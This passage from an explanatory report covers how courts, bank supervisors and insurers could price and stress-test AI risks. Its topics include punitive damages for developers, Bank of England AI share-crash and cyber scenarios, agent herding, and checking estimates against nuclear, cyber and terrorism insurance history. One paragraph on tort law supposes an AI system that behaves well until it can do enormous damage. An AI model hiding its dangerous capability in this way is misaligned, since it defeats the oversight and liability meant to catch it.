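The court therefore has to value a scenario that never happened, by estimating how large the disaster would have been, how likely it was and how likely the smaller accident was. If the disaster was ten times less likely than assumed, the award should be $4.75 billion. If the smaller accident was ten times less likely, the award should be $475 billion, nearly everything the developer and its insurers could pay. In a lawsuit over something like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, each side would hire its own experts, and if their estimates differed by a factor of eight, the award would change by about as much.

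US courts couldn't make such awards today. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, explains that current law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. According to Harvard College (2026), the version of this proposal he was due to present in February 2026 also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. That insurance would help pay awards as large as $47.5 billion, if insurers were willing to sell it.

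Other legal scholars doubt that lawsuits should have such a large role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, the risks that developers impose on everyone else.

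The main objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. In the example, a developer could avoid the $47.5 billion award by adding a filter that stops the smaller accident but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Its expected payments would fall by 95%, while the risk to the public would hardly change. The public would also lose the smaller accident's warning.

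Weil accepts that this is a problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. If they would reduce the larger risk only a tenth as much, a court might cut the award from $47.5 billion to $4.75 billion. This removes much of the incentive to hide small failures, but it depends on another quantity that nobody has measured, and the damages would no longer cover most of the larger risk.

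Some disasters may happen without smaller accidents first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages, so its developer would expect to pay nothing extra, however large the risk.

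## Stress tests of banks and insurers for AI shocks

A supervisor can stress-test a bank without estimating how likely a disaster is, whereas a court needs that estimate to set the punitive damages Weil proposes, and an insurer needs it to set a price. The supervisor assumes that the disaster happens and works out how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

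### A stress test step by step

The supervisor starts by choosing a shock. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) includes a scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points.

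Economists then estimate what the shock would do to output, jobs and asset prices. Staff at the Bank of England, which supervises the UK's banks and insurers, estimated that UK GDP would fall by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall would come from higher credit spreads and 36% from lower share prices.

The next step is to calculate losses. For each type of loan,

**Loss = amount lent × share of borrowers who default × share of the money the lender can't recover**

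The table below applies the scenario to an invented lender. The share prices and credit spreads come from the Bank of England's scenario, and the other figures are illustrative.

| What the lender holds | Amount | What happens in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | £100 billion | 2% default, 15% of the money lost | £0.3 billion |
| Consumer loans | £10 billion | 10% default, 80% lost | £0.8 billion |
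| Business loans | £50 billion | 8% default, 45% lost | £1.8 billion |
| Loans for AI data centres | £4 billion | 30% default, 50% lost | £0.6 billion |
| Corporate bonds | £10 billion | Prices fall by 14% | £1.4 billion |
| Shares | £2 billion | Prices fall by 45% | £0.9 billion |
| Total | | | £5.8 billion |

The bond loss comes from the rise in the credit spread. For each percentage point that a bond's interest rate rises, its price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration in years, a measure of how long investors wait for their money. These bonds have a duration of four years, so a 3.5-point rise cuts their price by about 14%.

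The lender starts with £14 billion of capital. Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe loans count for less than risky ones. Here that total is £100 billion, so the capital ratio is 14%. The lender earns £2.8 billion during the scenario, which pays for part of the £5.8 billion of losses, and its capital falls to £11 billion. Its surviving borrowers are now riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to £110 billion, so the ratio falls to 10%. If the supervisor's pass mark is 7%, the lender passes with £3.3 billion to spare.

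The last step is to look for knock-on effects. If the lender wants to restore its ratio to 12% but can't raise new capital, it has to cut its risk-weighted assets by about £18 billion, perhaps by refusing to renew business loans. If other lenders do the same, more firms fail, and the 8% default rate in the table is too low. Another £2 billion of losses would bring the ratio down to 8.2%.

### What a pass means

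The 10% ratio would be the same whether the scenario had a 1-in-20 or a 1-in-2,000 chance. Supervisors usually publish no probability. The Bank of England is currently testing private lending and investment with its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), which it warns is hypothetical and "not a forecast". It describes the scenario's severity as a tail-risk outcome, meaning a very bad one, but doesn't quantify it.

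Leaving out the scenario's probability avoids an argument that nobody could settle, and the supervisor can still find out which lenders are weakest. But it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the scenario. A mild scenario produces a reassuring result, and some banks have failed soon after passing a test.

### A fall in AI-related asset prices

The Bank of England concluded that UK banks could withstand its AI scenario because they had passed tests in 2024 and 2025 with worse economic effects. This argument is reasonable for the whole economy but weaker for an individual bank. If the invented lender had £12 billion of loans for AI data centres instead of £4 billion, it would lose another £1.2 billion and its ratio would fall to 8.9%, even though GDP followed the same path.

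The share price shock is severe and amounts to a general crash that starts with AI. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022. If only their shares fell, they would have to lose 90% of their value to bring the index down by 45%. If they lost 60%, the other companies would have to lose 30% on average.

Debt is harder to test because AI companies are borrowing quickly. The investment-grade figures below cover only the five largest builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers.

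| US bond market | AI companies' share of existing debt, end of 2025 | Their share of new debt in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade (safer) | 3% | Over 15%, by early May |
| High yield (riskier) | 1% | 41%, excluding refinancing |

A stress test based on balance sheets from the end of 2025 would show little AI debt in either market. Forecasts of borrowing have also risen. In December 2025 analysts expected hyperscalers to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 they expected over $1 trillion. In November the Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

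The share of the money that lenders would lose is also uncertain. Most of the debt for AI investment so far runs for more than ten years and pays for buildings and facilities, but a data centre that can't support the latest chips may become outdated much sooner. A lender that seized a data centre after a crash would be trying to sell it when few companies wanted more computing power. The 50% loss in the table is a guess, and lenders have little experience on which to base a better estimate.

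Lenders may also not know how much they could lose. Some technology companies invest in AI developers that then buy their products. Suppose a chipmaker invests £10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. A lender with loans to both might count them as two separate risks, even though a fall in demand for AI would hurt both companies. Other debt is owed by separate legal entities, off the technology companies' balance sheets, where it is hard to tell who would bear the loss. To fill these gaps, supervisors would need to know who lends to each entity, what guarantees it has and when its leases end.

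Losses on AI shares could spread to government debt. By late June, hedge funds had borrowed about £85 billion, net of their own lending, against UK government bonds, known as gilts. Many of these funds also trade shares. A fund that lost heavily on AI companies might have to sell its gilts to repay loans, pushing up the government's borrowing costs. In the Bank of England's scenario, the gilt and US government bond markets keep working well. The Bank acknowledges that the consequences could have been more significant if these markets had come under pressure, so the mild overall result depends partly on their working well.

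Markets faced a small real test in the autumn. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, but only limited spillovers between markets. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that share prices had fallen sharply and that the Bank still considered them stretched. It is encouraging that markets coped with those falls, but this is little evidence of how they would cope with a 45% crash.

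### When AI works too well

In the share price scenario, AI disappoints investors. Banks could also lose money if AI succeeds quickly, because it might replace workers who have mortgages and put companies out of business before they repay their loans. In its July analysis, the Bank of England left the effects on jobs to later work.

An ordinary recession scenario is a poor substitute for an AI scenario, because rapid automation could raise output while cutting jobs. Output and employment usually fall together in a recession, so a model built on past recessions can predict defaults from GDP. If GDP grew while jobs disappeared, a lender using such a model would predict fewer defaults even as more of its borrowers lost their income.

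A lender stress-testing its mortgages for AI job losses would need to know which borrowers have jobs that AI could take over. A mortgage application records a salary and an employer, but not how much of the work a machine could do or how long the borrower would need to find another job. The lender would also need to know whether job losses would be concentrated in one area, since house prices there might fall as well, reducing what it recovers from each borrower who defaults.

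The effect on companies is easier to trace. Suppose a software company earns £10 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, and owes £60 million at 9%, so it pays £5.4 million a year in interest. If a cheaper AI product halves its earnings to £5 million, they no longer cover the interest. Debts of six times earnings are common among companies that private funds own or lend to. In Bank of England data on more than 520 such companies in the UK, the median was about six.

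In early 2026, fears about AI contributed to a sharp fall in software companies' share prices. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, notes growing concern about private lenders' exposure to these companies. Losses on the loans could take longer to appear. Only about 5% of the private loans in the Bank's data fall due by the end of 2027, but half do by 2030. A company that can still pay its interest may not fail until it has to refinance, so a one-year test could miss much of the damage.

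The current test of private markets runs for five years, which is long enough to include many of those refinancings. A geopolitical crisis, rather than AI, causes the shock in its scenario. Share prices fall by 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the UK economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI companies' valuations also fall and AI development slows. The test therefore won't show what would happen to these companies if AI advanced faster than expected.

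### Trading agents that sell together

AI agents could worsen a fall in prices if they all respond to it in the same way. Suppose 20 funds hold the same shares and each has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that more than half of them sell is less than one in a million. If all 20 follow the same AI model, the chance is one in ten. The sales push prices down, other funds have to sell to repay loans, and prices fall again.

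AI systems trading on their own don't appear to be a large risk yet. The Bank of England found that trading firms mainly use the more autonomous systems for research, coding and monitoring instead. But a firm might hand over more decisions if one of these systems beat its existing models in tests, and its competitors might follow.

A supervisor would need to know which firms' trading agents use the same underlying model, what instructions the firms give them and how much money they control. Even then, it couldn't tell from past trading records how the agents would behave in a crash. Agents using the same model could sell at the same moment even if their firms had given them different instructions. Different models trained on similar data could also trade alike.

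The Bank of England is trying to produce the missing evidence by simulation. Its partner in Project Logos is the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. They plan to let agents based on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market and observe their behaviour. Researchers could give the agents the same bad news many times, changing one model or instruction at a time, to see when they start to sell together. Breeden suggests this work could also help find goals for the agents that take financial stability into account.

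A simulation can show that herding is possible and what makes it more likely, but not how large the sales would be in a real market, where human traders might buy or might panic too.

### Cyberattacks and unfixed software

A cyberattack can halt a bank's services without reducing its capital. If attackers disabled the invented lender's payment system, its capital ratio would still be 14% that evening, but its customers couldn't pay their rent or staff. Supervisors therefore need to test how quickly a bank can restore its services, as well as how much money it would lose.

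The July report sets out three scenarios for AI and cyberattacks. They depend on how fast AI's hacking abilities improve, how soon criminals and hostile states get hold of them, and how quickly firms adapt. The central quantity is the backlog of software weaknesses that firms know about but haven't fixed.

| Scenario | What happens to defences | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|
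| Best case | Defenders stay ahead and the backlog is stable | Constant repairs, some of which cause outages |
| Alternative | Large firms adapt but smaller suppliers lag behind | One shared supplier fails and disrupts many firms |
| Worst case | The backlog rises sharply | Attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments and trading |

Suppose a bank normally finds 100 weaknesses a month and fixes all of them. AI raises the number it finds to 300, and the bank doubles its repairs to 200. After a year, it has 1,200 unfixed weaknesses. If one repair in 500 causes an outage, the extra repairs also raise outages from about two a year to about five. These figures are illustrative, but the increase in discoveries is real. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month in 2026, about 20 times its usual number.

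None of the three scenarios has a probability or a loss estimate. The evidence behind them also has a large gap, because supervisors have no measured success rate for attacks on defended networks. Nobody was defending the simulated company networks in AISI's trials, but a bank has security staff who would try to stop the attack.

Supervisors also need a map of shared suppliers, including the smaller companies whose software is built into larger products. Without that map, a tester can ask each bank what it would do if a cloud company failed, but can't tell whether every bank plans to switch to the same replacement. The UK has a regime for overseeing technology providers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not yet brought any provider into it.

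Banks are also preparing for cyberattacks that get through. In October, Breeden said banks could no longer assume their defences would hold, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). She wants them to consider "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank runs its core services on systems entirely separate from its main network. A stress test could check whether this works by giving a bank clean machines and timing how long it takes to make its first payment.

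### What the Bank of England has agreed to test

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The committee also accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach.

Breeden rejected that description in her reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but didn't promise a separate one for AI. She said the Bank of England would analyse a range of AI scenarios itself, make sure its wider stress tests covered them, and add AI to its cyber tests. She wrote that the evidence at that time suggested financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, although the risk could grow rapidly.

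Breeden sounded more worried by the summer. In her 29 June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that AI's progress that spring had surprised central bankers and that they should prepare for more surprises. The July report followed with the share price and cyber scenarios. By October she was calling AI a "systemic risk" to the global financial system.

On 21 October, Claims Journal published a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that AI was among the options for the Bank of England's next system-wide exploratory scenario. One source said no decision had been made. In November the Bank confirmed a narrower plan. Its 2027 cyber stress test will include a scenario with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities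 would practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. An industry group had rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider in October.

The cyber test meets only part of the committee's request, because the committee also asked for something that would prepare firms for market shocks. So far, only the Bank of England's own staff have worked through the AI share price scenario. A bank learns much more from finding its own AI loans and deciding what it would sell than from reading that the sector would survive.

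The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* describes an exercise in which participants report how a scenario would affect them and what they would do about it. The Bank then looks at how their actions would interact. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling £2 billion of bonds, but the likely buyers would take only £10 billion in total. Any one fund could carry out its plan, but together they would be trying to sell £20 billion. Ordinary stress tests of individual banks would miss this problem.

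The drawback is that these exercises are slow. The private markets exercise began in December 2025 with 46 institutions, and its final report is due in the first half of 2027. If an AI exercise started in the middle of 2027 and took as long, its results would arrive in the second half of 2028. The length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about 16-fold in 16 months at the four-month doubling time Breeden cited in June. The Bank of England could reduce the problem by updating its own scenarios every few months and saving the full exercise for questions that only firms can answer, such as which assets they would sell.

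### Starting from a failure

In a reverse stress test, the supervisor specifies a bad outcome and the bank has to find events that would cause it, so the supervisor doesn't have to choose the right scenario in advance. In 2026 the European Central Bank ran one for geopolitical risk, asking 110 banks to identify events that could cut their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Different banks might choose different events, such as a war that cut off their borrowers' energy supplies or sanctions that closed their largest foreign business.

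The same method works for AI. The invented lender ends the share price scenario with £3.3 billion more capital than it needs to pass. It can calculate how much worse each assumption would have to be, on its own, to use up that surplus. Risk-weighted assets stay at £110 billion throughout the table.

| Assumption | In the scenario | Needed to reach the 7% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Business borrowers who default | 8% | 23% |
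| Loans for AI data centres | £4 billion | £26 billion |
| Fall in corporate bond prices | 14% | 47% |
| Earnings before losses | £2.8 billion | A loss of £0.5 billion |

Each of these looks remote, but the lender would also reach the pass mark through a combination of smaller changes, with 13% of business borrowers defaulting, true AI lending of £12 billion and a 24% fall in bond prices. All three could follow from one event, such as a sudden collapse in demand for AI services that also revealed how many borrowers depended on it.

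The lender can now ask more useful questions, neither of which requires a probability. It can check whether its AI lending is £4 billion once it includes loans to investment funds that lend to data centres. It can also look for a cause of the earnings loss, such as a cyberattack that closed its services for weeks and drove customers away.

In a reverse stress test, a bank can choose a disaster so extreme that nobody would expect it to prepare, or one for which it already has a good response. And when 110 banks choose their own scenarios, the supervisor can't add up their losses, because the events might never happen together. The results are therefore better for finding scenarios to include in a later, common stress test than for estimating total losses.

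### Testing insurers in real time

An insurer can lose money on both its policies and its investments. In the pricing example, a long outage at an AI supplier cost an insurer $600 million in claims. Suppose the insurer also holds $1 billion of corporate bonds and $400 million of shares, and the outage sets off the Bank of England's share price scenario. The bonds lose $140 million and the shares lose $180 million, so the total loss is $920 million. A stress test limited to claims would miss about a third of this loss.

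An insurer could also run short of cash even if it has enough assets on paper. The bonds it planned to sell to pay claims may be hard to sell in the week of the outage, and its reinsurers may be dealing with the same outage at hundreds of other firms.

In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, held a live exercise called the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST). Insurers had to respond to a series of simulated events over a short period, whereas in an ordinary stress test they receive the complete scenario and have time to calculate their answers. The regulator wanted to measure whether insurers would have enough capital and cash, see how well their managers handled the events, and improve its own plans for a market-wide crisis.

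A live version of the invoice scenario would show why this matters for AI. On Monday the insurer might hear only that a few customers had paid the wrong accounts. On Tuesday it would learn that they all used the same model, and its managers would have to decide whether to warn other customers, stop selling new policies or call their reinsurers. By Wednesday the supervisor would want an estimate of the total loss. Even an insurer with plenty of capital couldn't give one if it had never asked its customers which models they used.

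## How the figures can be checked before the event happens

Banks check their everyday risk estimates by backtesting, which means comparing past estimates with what happened afterwards. A trading desk that reports a 1-in-100 daily VaR should lose more than that amount on two or three of a year's 250 trading days. If it loses more than that on ten days, the bank knows within a year that the estimate was too low.

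The same test is nearly useless for a 1-in-200 annual VaR, because an insurer would have to wait about 500 years to expect two or three such losses. A supervisor who rejected any model if the insurer's losses exceeded the VaR even once in ten years would wrongly reject a correct model only about 5% of the time. But a model that put the annual chance of such a loss at 1 in 200 when it was really 1 in 50 would pass 82% of the time. The insurer's customers would also have replaced their AI systems several times over those ten years.

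### Testing the parts of an estimate

An insurer that can't test the final figure can ask a second team to repeat the estimate without seeing the first team's numbers. Two teams' estimates can differ widely, as they have in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant owners to calculate the chance of core damage, in which a reactor overheats and its fuel is damaged or melts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared the calculations for Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, two plants built to the same design. By these calculations, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. The group blames the gap on the lack of minimum standards for the calculations.

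If two estimates of the same chance differ by a factor of 20, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 4.5 or more. An insurer learns less when the estimates agree, because both teams may have left out the same cause or, as with the two Lloyd's estimates of US cyber losses, used similar methods.

Varying the inputs shows which assumptions deserve more work. In the event tree for the invoice scenario, doubling any of the four figures doubles the frequency of the worst outcome, so the figure with the widest plausible range matters most. If the provider's testing might miss between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 faulty updates, and customers' checks might miss between 1 in 10 errors and all of them, the analyst should investigate the customers' checks first, because their range spans a factor of ten and the testing range a factor of four. Varying the inputs can't reveal a missing one.

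The customers' checks are also the easiest step to test. The insurer could send 40 invoices with altered account numbers to customers who have agreed to take part. If customers missed 20 of them, the chance of a miss would be about 1 in 2 rather than the assumed 1 in 4, and the estimated frequency of the worst outcome would double to 0.02 a year. The test invoices would have to resemble the errors that get past the provider's own testing, since those are probably harder to spot.

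### Counting near misses

Near misses let an analyst test several steps at once. The analyst estimates the chance that each one would have become a disaster, adds up these chances, and divides the total by the years of operation. Suppose AI providers had four near misses in a combined 60 years of operation, with chances of 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The estimated frequency would be 0.18/60, or 0.3% per provider each year. If another analyst put the first chance at 30%, that one judgment would roughly double the estimate, to about 0.6%.

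The NRC has used this method since the early 1980s, first to check the Rasmussen Report. That 1975 government-commissioned study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to an NRC briefing, a committee that reviewed the report had recommended using more data from working plants.

The results were far more worrying than those of the Rasmussen Report. An NRC notice (1982) gives a frequency of severe core damage of between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 590 to 1 in 220, for 1969 to 1979. The estimate includes three major events: the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which did damage the core, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

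The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, reviewed the same events and concluded that this frequency was 30 times too high, according to a letter from the NRC (1983). That would put it between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700. But the institute added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any near misses from after 1979, which automatically lowers the rate. It also lowered its estimate to reflect the expected effect of repairs made after past accidents, which is reasonable for predicting future accidents but not for judging how dangerous the plants had been. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, cautioned the NRC against using calculated risks as the sole or main basis for decisions, because there were so few real accidents to check them against.

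Near misses are more reliable for spotting a trend than for estimating a frequency. Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, told the NRC's chairman that the chance of core damage had fallen since the 1970s, but that its absolute level remained very uncertain. A few events dominated the yearly totals. The Browns Ferry fire made up 93% of the 1975 total, and Three Mile Island made up nearly all of the 1979 total, although staff had identified 34 near misses that year.

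Taylor's data also show why counts of AI incidents can mislead. The most serious near misses disappeared in the 1980s, while the least serious ones continued at a fairly steady rate, so an analyst who only counted near misses would have overlooked most of the improvement. With AI, a count could instead hide a worsening risk, if the number of minor incidents stayed steady while a few others came much closer to disaster.

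### What nuclear insurers' premiums implied

Market prices offer another check, because an insurer that sells cover stands to lose money if its estimate is too low. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked backwards from nuclear premiums to the accident rate they implied. One pool of insurers charged at least $1 million a year to cover a reactor for up to $300 million of property damage. About 70% of the premium was available for claims, and about 75% of past claims by value came from accidents that used up the full cover. The implied chance of such an accident is

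**$1 million × 0.70 × 0.75 / $300 million = 1 in 571 per reactor-year**

The pool's highest premium, $1.75 million, implies a chance of 1 in 327. After adjusting for refunds and investment income and also considering liability cover, Chernick and colleagues settled on about 1 in 400, with a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

That is 50 times the Rasmussen Report's figure. In the appendix to his study of insurers as regulators, Trout cites the gap as evidence of insurers' foresight and writes that a 1992 retrospective study proved them more accurate. That study is Taylor's report, which doesn't mention insurers and warns against relying on the absolute level of its estimates.

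The premiums also date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, while the Rasmussen Report came out four years before it. The accident affects the formula too, since the 75% share comes almost entirely from that one loss. A better test of foresight would use premiums from before the accident. Chernick and colleagues mention a 1973 calculation of this kind, which gave 1 in 1,700. They doubt its method, but if the figure is roughly right, insurers already put the risk at about 12 times the Rasmussen Report's figure before they had a major accident to learn from.

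A premium also includes a risk load, so it can make an accident look more likely than the insurer believes. Chernick and colleagues assume this load was negligible, partly because even a total loss would have cost insurers only about 4% of a year's profits. But the underwriters in Kunreuther's survey charged 2.7 times the expected loss for a leaking tank when experts disagreed about the probability. If nuclear insurers did the same, and their premium implied a probability of 1 in 400, they would have believed it was closer to 1 in 1,100.

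The two estimates also cover different events. The Rasmussen Report estimated the chance of a core melt, but an accident can exhaust a property policy without a core melt. Chernick and colleagues warn that the figures are not strictly comparable.

The table below compares both rates with the number of core-damage accidents at standard water-cooled commercial reactors in the US. The first row uses Chernick and colleagues' count of reactor-years. The second extends that count by six reactor-years a month, their figure for 1981, so it is a minimum. The third assumes roughly 100 reactors in operation since 1990.

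| Period ending | Reactor-years | Accidents expected at 1 in 400 | Accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 | Actual accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1981 | 517 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 1 |
| December 1990 | At least 1,200 | 3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2026 | About 4,500 | 11 | 0.2 | 1 |

In 1981 the insurers' rate fitted the record much better than the Rasmussen Report's estimate did. By 2026 the observed rate was about 1 in 4,500, which is one-eleventh of the rate the premiums implied and 4 times the Rasmussen Report's estimate. Operators made the plants safer after Three Mile Island, so the later years are not a fair test of either figure. Taylor reports that improvements made one emergency cooling system between 5 and 100 times as reliable. The insurers were probably about right for the reactors of the 1970s and much too pessimistic for those that followed.

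### Cyber, pandemic and terrorism losses

For other kinds of insurance, Trout relies mainly on loss ratios, which are claims divided by premiums. He describes 40% to 60% as a typical target. A ratio above 90% suggests insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

Cyber insurers came through several large events without much trouble. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused $60 million in insured losses and the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion, but the industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Among insurers that cover the largest and most complex cyber risks, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

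Trout concludes that insurers had successfully priced in these events, but a ratio of 32.4% falls in the range that he associates with overcharging. NotPetya also led to claims under property policies, which don't count towards the cyber ratio. Even in 2022, cyber premiums worldwide were just over $9 billion, so $3 billion of claims on cyber policies alone would have noticeably raised the ratio five years earlier.

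An insurer can learn very little about its catastrophe risk from its loss ratio until a catastrophe happens. Suppose it collects $100 million a year in premiums, pays $45 million in ordinary claims, and ignores a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $3 billion loss. Its expected loss ratio is 75%, but in 99 years out of 100 it will report 45% and appear to have priced the risk correctly.

Cyber loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the Covid-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems and gave criminals new ways to frighten people. He therefore counts the rise as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than to price cyber risk. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to earlier levels, which supports his explanation. But the claims were still for cyberattacks, the risk these insurers specialise in.

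Life insurers coped fairly well with the pandemic because they had modelled pandemics for years and EU rules required them to hold capital against one. Insurers that covered business interruption had heavy losses because they had not expected long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Before September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

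### Do insurers price recognised risks well?

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk competently if they recognise it, even when its probability is uncertain, but fail badly when they have not thought of it. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if regulators accepted this conclusion, though he says the company did not fund the research.

| Case | Trout's classification | Result | Complication |
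|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Recognised | Profitable | Cover has barely risen since 1957, after inflation |
| Cyber catastrophes | Recognised | Loss ratios mostly on target | Exclusions and limits, and no extreme event so far |
| Pandemic, life insurance | Recognised | Coped fairly well | Insurers had data on past epidemics |
| Pandemic, business interruption | Unrecognised | Heavy losses | Many insurers thought they had excluded it |
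| Terrorism before 2001 | Unrecognised | $32.5 billion loss | Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions |

Policy limits explain part of the success. Nuclear insurers never had to price the worst accidents, because their policies pay only up to a fixed amount and a 1957 US law provided government support for larger losses. Trout acknowledges the limits in both nuclear and cyber insurance. Because of these limits, the profits show only that insurers can price the part of a risk they choose to keep.

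The choice of cases may also make insurers look better than they are. All the chosen markets still exist, and insurers that fail or withdraw drop out of later loss ratios. Trout does not include underground chemical tanks, a risk that insurers recognised but mostly refused to cover.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because Trout sorted the risks after learning how each one turned out. US insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and chose to charge nothing for it. Trout says they failed to foresee the scale of the attacks. But almost any badly priced risk can be called unrecognised if the category is narrow enough, and then no case could disprove the rule. Insurers that tried to exclude pandemics had plainly thought of them too, though not of long lockdowns.

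Some of the evidence supports Trout. The nuclear pool inspects each plant and adds surcharges for engineering problems, and its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that is usually private. This suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that they know how often a typical plant will have an accident.

For a fair test, insurers would have to say in advance which AI losses they recognise and what they charge for each. They can't do this for the AI exposure in their older policies, which Trout and colleagues compare with terrorism risk before 2001. So even if Trout's rule is right, it gives little reason to trust the prices most insurers charge for AI risk today.

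### The stress tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A stress test can also go unchecked for years if the shock it describes doesn't happen. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy US mortgages from lenders and guarantee that investors will be repaid. From 2002 to 2008, their regulator used a stress test to set how much capital they needed (Roland, 2015, *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds*). In September 2008, the government had to take control of both companies.

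Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part of the test that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform. They found two main faults. The regulator never changed the model or re-estimated its parameters while the rule was in force, so the test did not reflect how newer mortgages were behaving. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

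The two faults made each other worse. Suppose a company holds capital equal to 2.5% of its mortgages. Its loss is the share of borrowers who default multiplied by the share of their debt it can't recover.

| | Mild fall in house prices | Severe fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Old default model | 3% × 20% = 0.6% | 7% × 40% = 2.8% |
| Updated default model | 5% × 20% = 1.0% | 12% × 40% = 4.8% |

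The company passes comfortably with the old model and the mild scenario. It would still pass if the regulator updated only the model, but would fail narrowly if the regulator changed only the scenario. If the regulator updated both, the company would lose nearly twice its capital.

The regulator could have found the first fault before a crash. Borrowers default every year, so it could have compared predicted defaults with actual defaults and re-estimated the model when they diverged. The second fault was harder to detect, because years of rising prices gave little evidence of how far prices could fall. Another team might have chosen a harsher scenario, but it would have had to defend that choice while house prices were still rising.

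Publishing the method did not prevent the failure. An earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), describes the test as complex and fully disclosed. Outsiders could have pointed out the test's faults, but this would have helped only if the regulator had acted on them. Disclosure may have done some harm, since a company that knows the test in advance can choose mortgages that the model wrongly treats as safe.

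AI changes much faster than mortgages do, so a supervisor running an AI stress test would need to set a date for re-estimating each part of the test and publish how far off the last predictions were.

### The retracted climate damage estimate

Central banks recently had to deal with an error in a long-term estimate they were already using. In 2024 *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They used some 40 years of data from about 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, then projected the damage from future warming. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a forum of central banks and supervisors, used the study to update the economic damage in its climate scenarios. Banks and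 supervisors use such scenarios in climate stress tests.

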